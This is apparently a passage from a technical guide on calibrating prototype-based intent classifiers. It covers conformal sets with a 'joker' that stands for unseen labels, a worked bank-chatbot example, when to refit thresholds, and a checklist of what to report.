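Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, extend the guarantee to new labels. They prove that ordinary conformal sets can miss the target by as much as the probability that the next label is new. Their sets may include a "joker" that stands for all labels not yet observed. The method leaves the joker out only if a test gives enough evidence that the label isn't new. The simplest version of the test looks only at how many labels $M_1$ occur exactly once among $n$ examples, and computes

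$$\psi = \frac{M_1 + 1}{n+1}$$

This is close to a classical estimate of the chance that the next label is new. The builder divides the permitted error between missing a known label and wrongly leaving out the joker. A further share can go to a test that drops all known labels when the label is almost certainly new. If $\psi$ is no larger than the joker's share, the set omits the joker. A more powerful version also compares the new input with the examples whose labels occur once. With a permitted error of 10%, the final set contains the right label, or the joker if the label is new, at least 90% of the time.

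On photographs of celebrities, the method met its 80% target at every sample size, while ordinary conformal sets fell short when many of the people in the test were new. The version that worked best uses the data to decide how to divide the error, and the exact guarantee doesn't cover it.

The exchangeability assumption is a serious obstacle for the bank. Its builder wrote exactly five examples for each intent, so no label occurs exactly once, and $\psi$ is 1/26, or about 4%. This is below the 5% error allotted to the joker, so the method would leave the joker out of every set, however many customers ask about sports. The builder would need a random sample of real requests, each labeled by topic, including unsupported topics. If 40 topics occurred once among 500 requests, $\psi$ would be 41/501, or about 8%. The guarantee would still lapse if customers began asking about different topics.

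### When to repeat the fit

Changing the encoder requires a new map and threshold, as Tacheny's results show, and so does changing the number of examples per prototype. In the earlier example with five requests per prototype, a typical known-class request had a cosine of 0.80 with its prototype and an unrelated request had 0.64, so the midpoint, 0.72, is a natural threshold. With one request per prototype, the cosines fall to 0.70 and 0.56, and the same threshold rejects the typical known-class request.

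Adding classes changes the softmax confidence of old queries. At a scale of 10, a request with a cosine of 0.9 with its own prototype and 0.6 with the other four has a confidence of 0.83. If the bank adds an intent whose prototype has a cosine of 0.85 with the request, the confidence falls to 0.55. The old map from confidence to probability was fitted with five intents, so it would give the wrong probability for this request. The builder should periodically label a random sample of recent requests, including rejected ones, to see whether the share of unseen requests has changed.

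### What to report

A report on a prototype classifier should state:

- the encoder and its version, the distance or similarity, any centring or normalisation, and the scale or temperature
- the number of classes, the number of examples per class, and how many tasks and queries the test used
- the score, the fitted map, and the source and size of the data used to fit it
- accuracy, ECE with its bins, and the Brier score or log loss on known-class queries, with a reliability diagram that shows how many queries each bin holds
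- where the unseen inputs came from, with separate AUROCs for close and remote ones
- the threshold, the data used to choose it, and the false acceptance and false rejection rates on other data, with counts
- the expected share of unseen inputs in use, and the share of accepted inputs that would then be unseen
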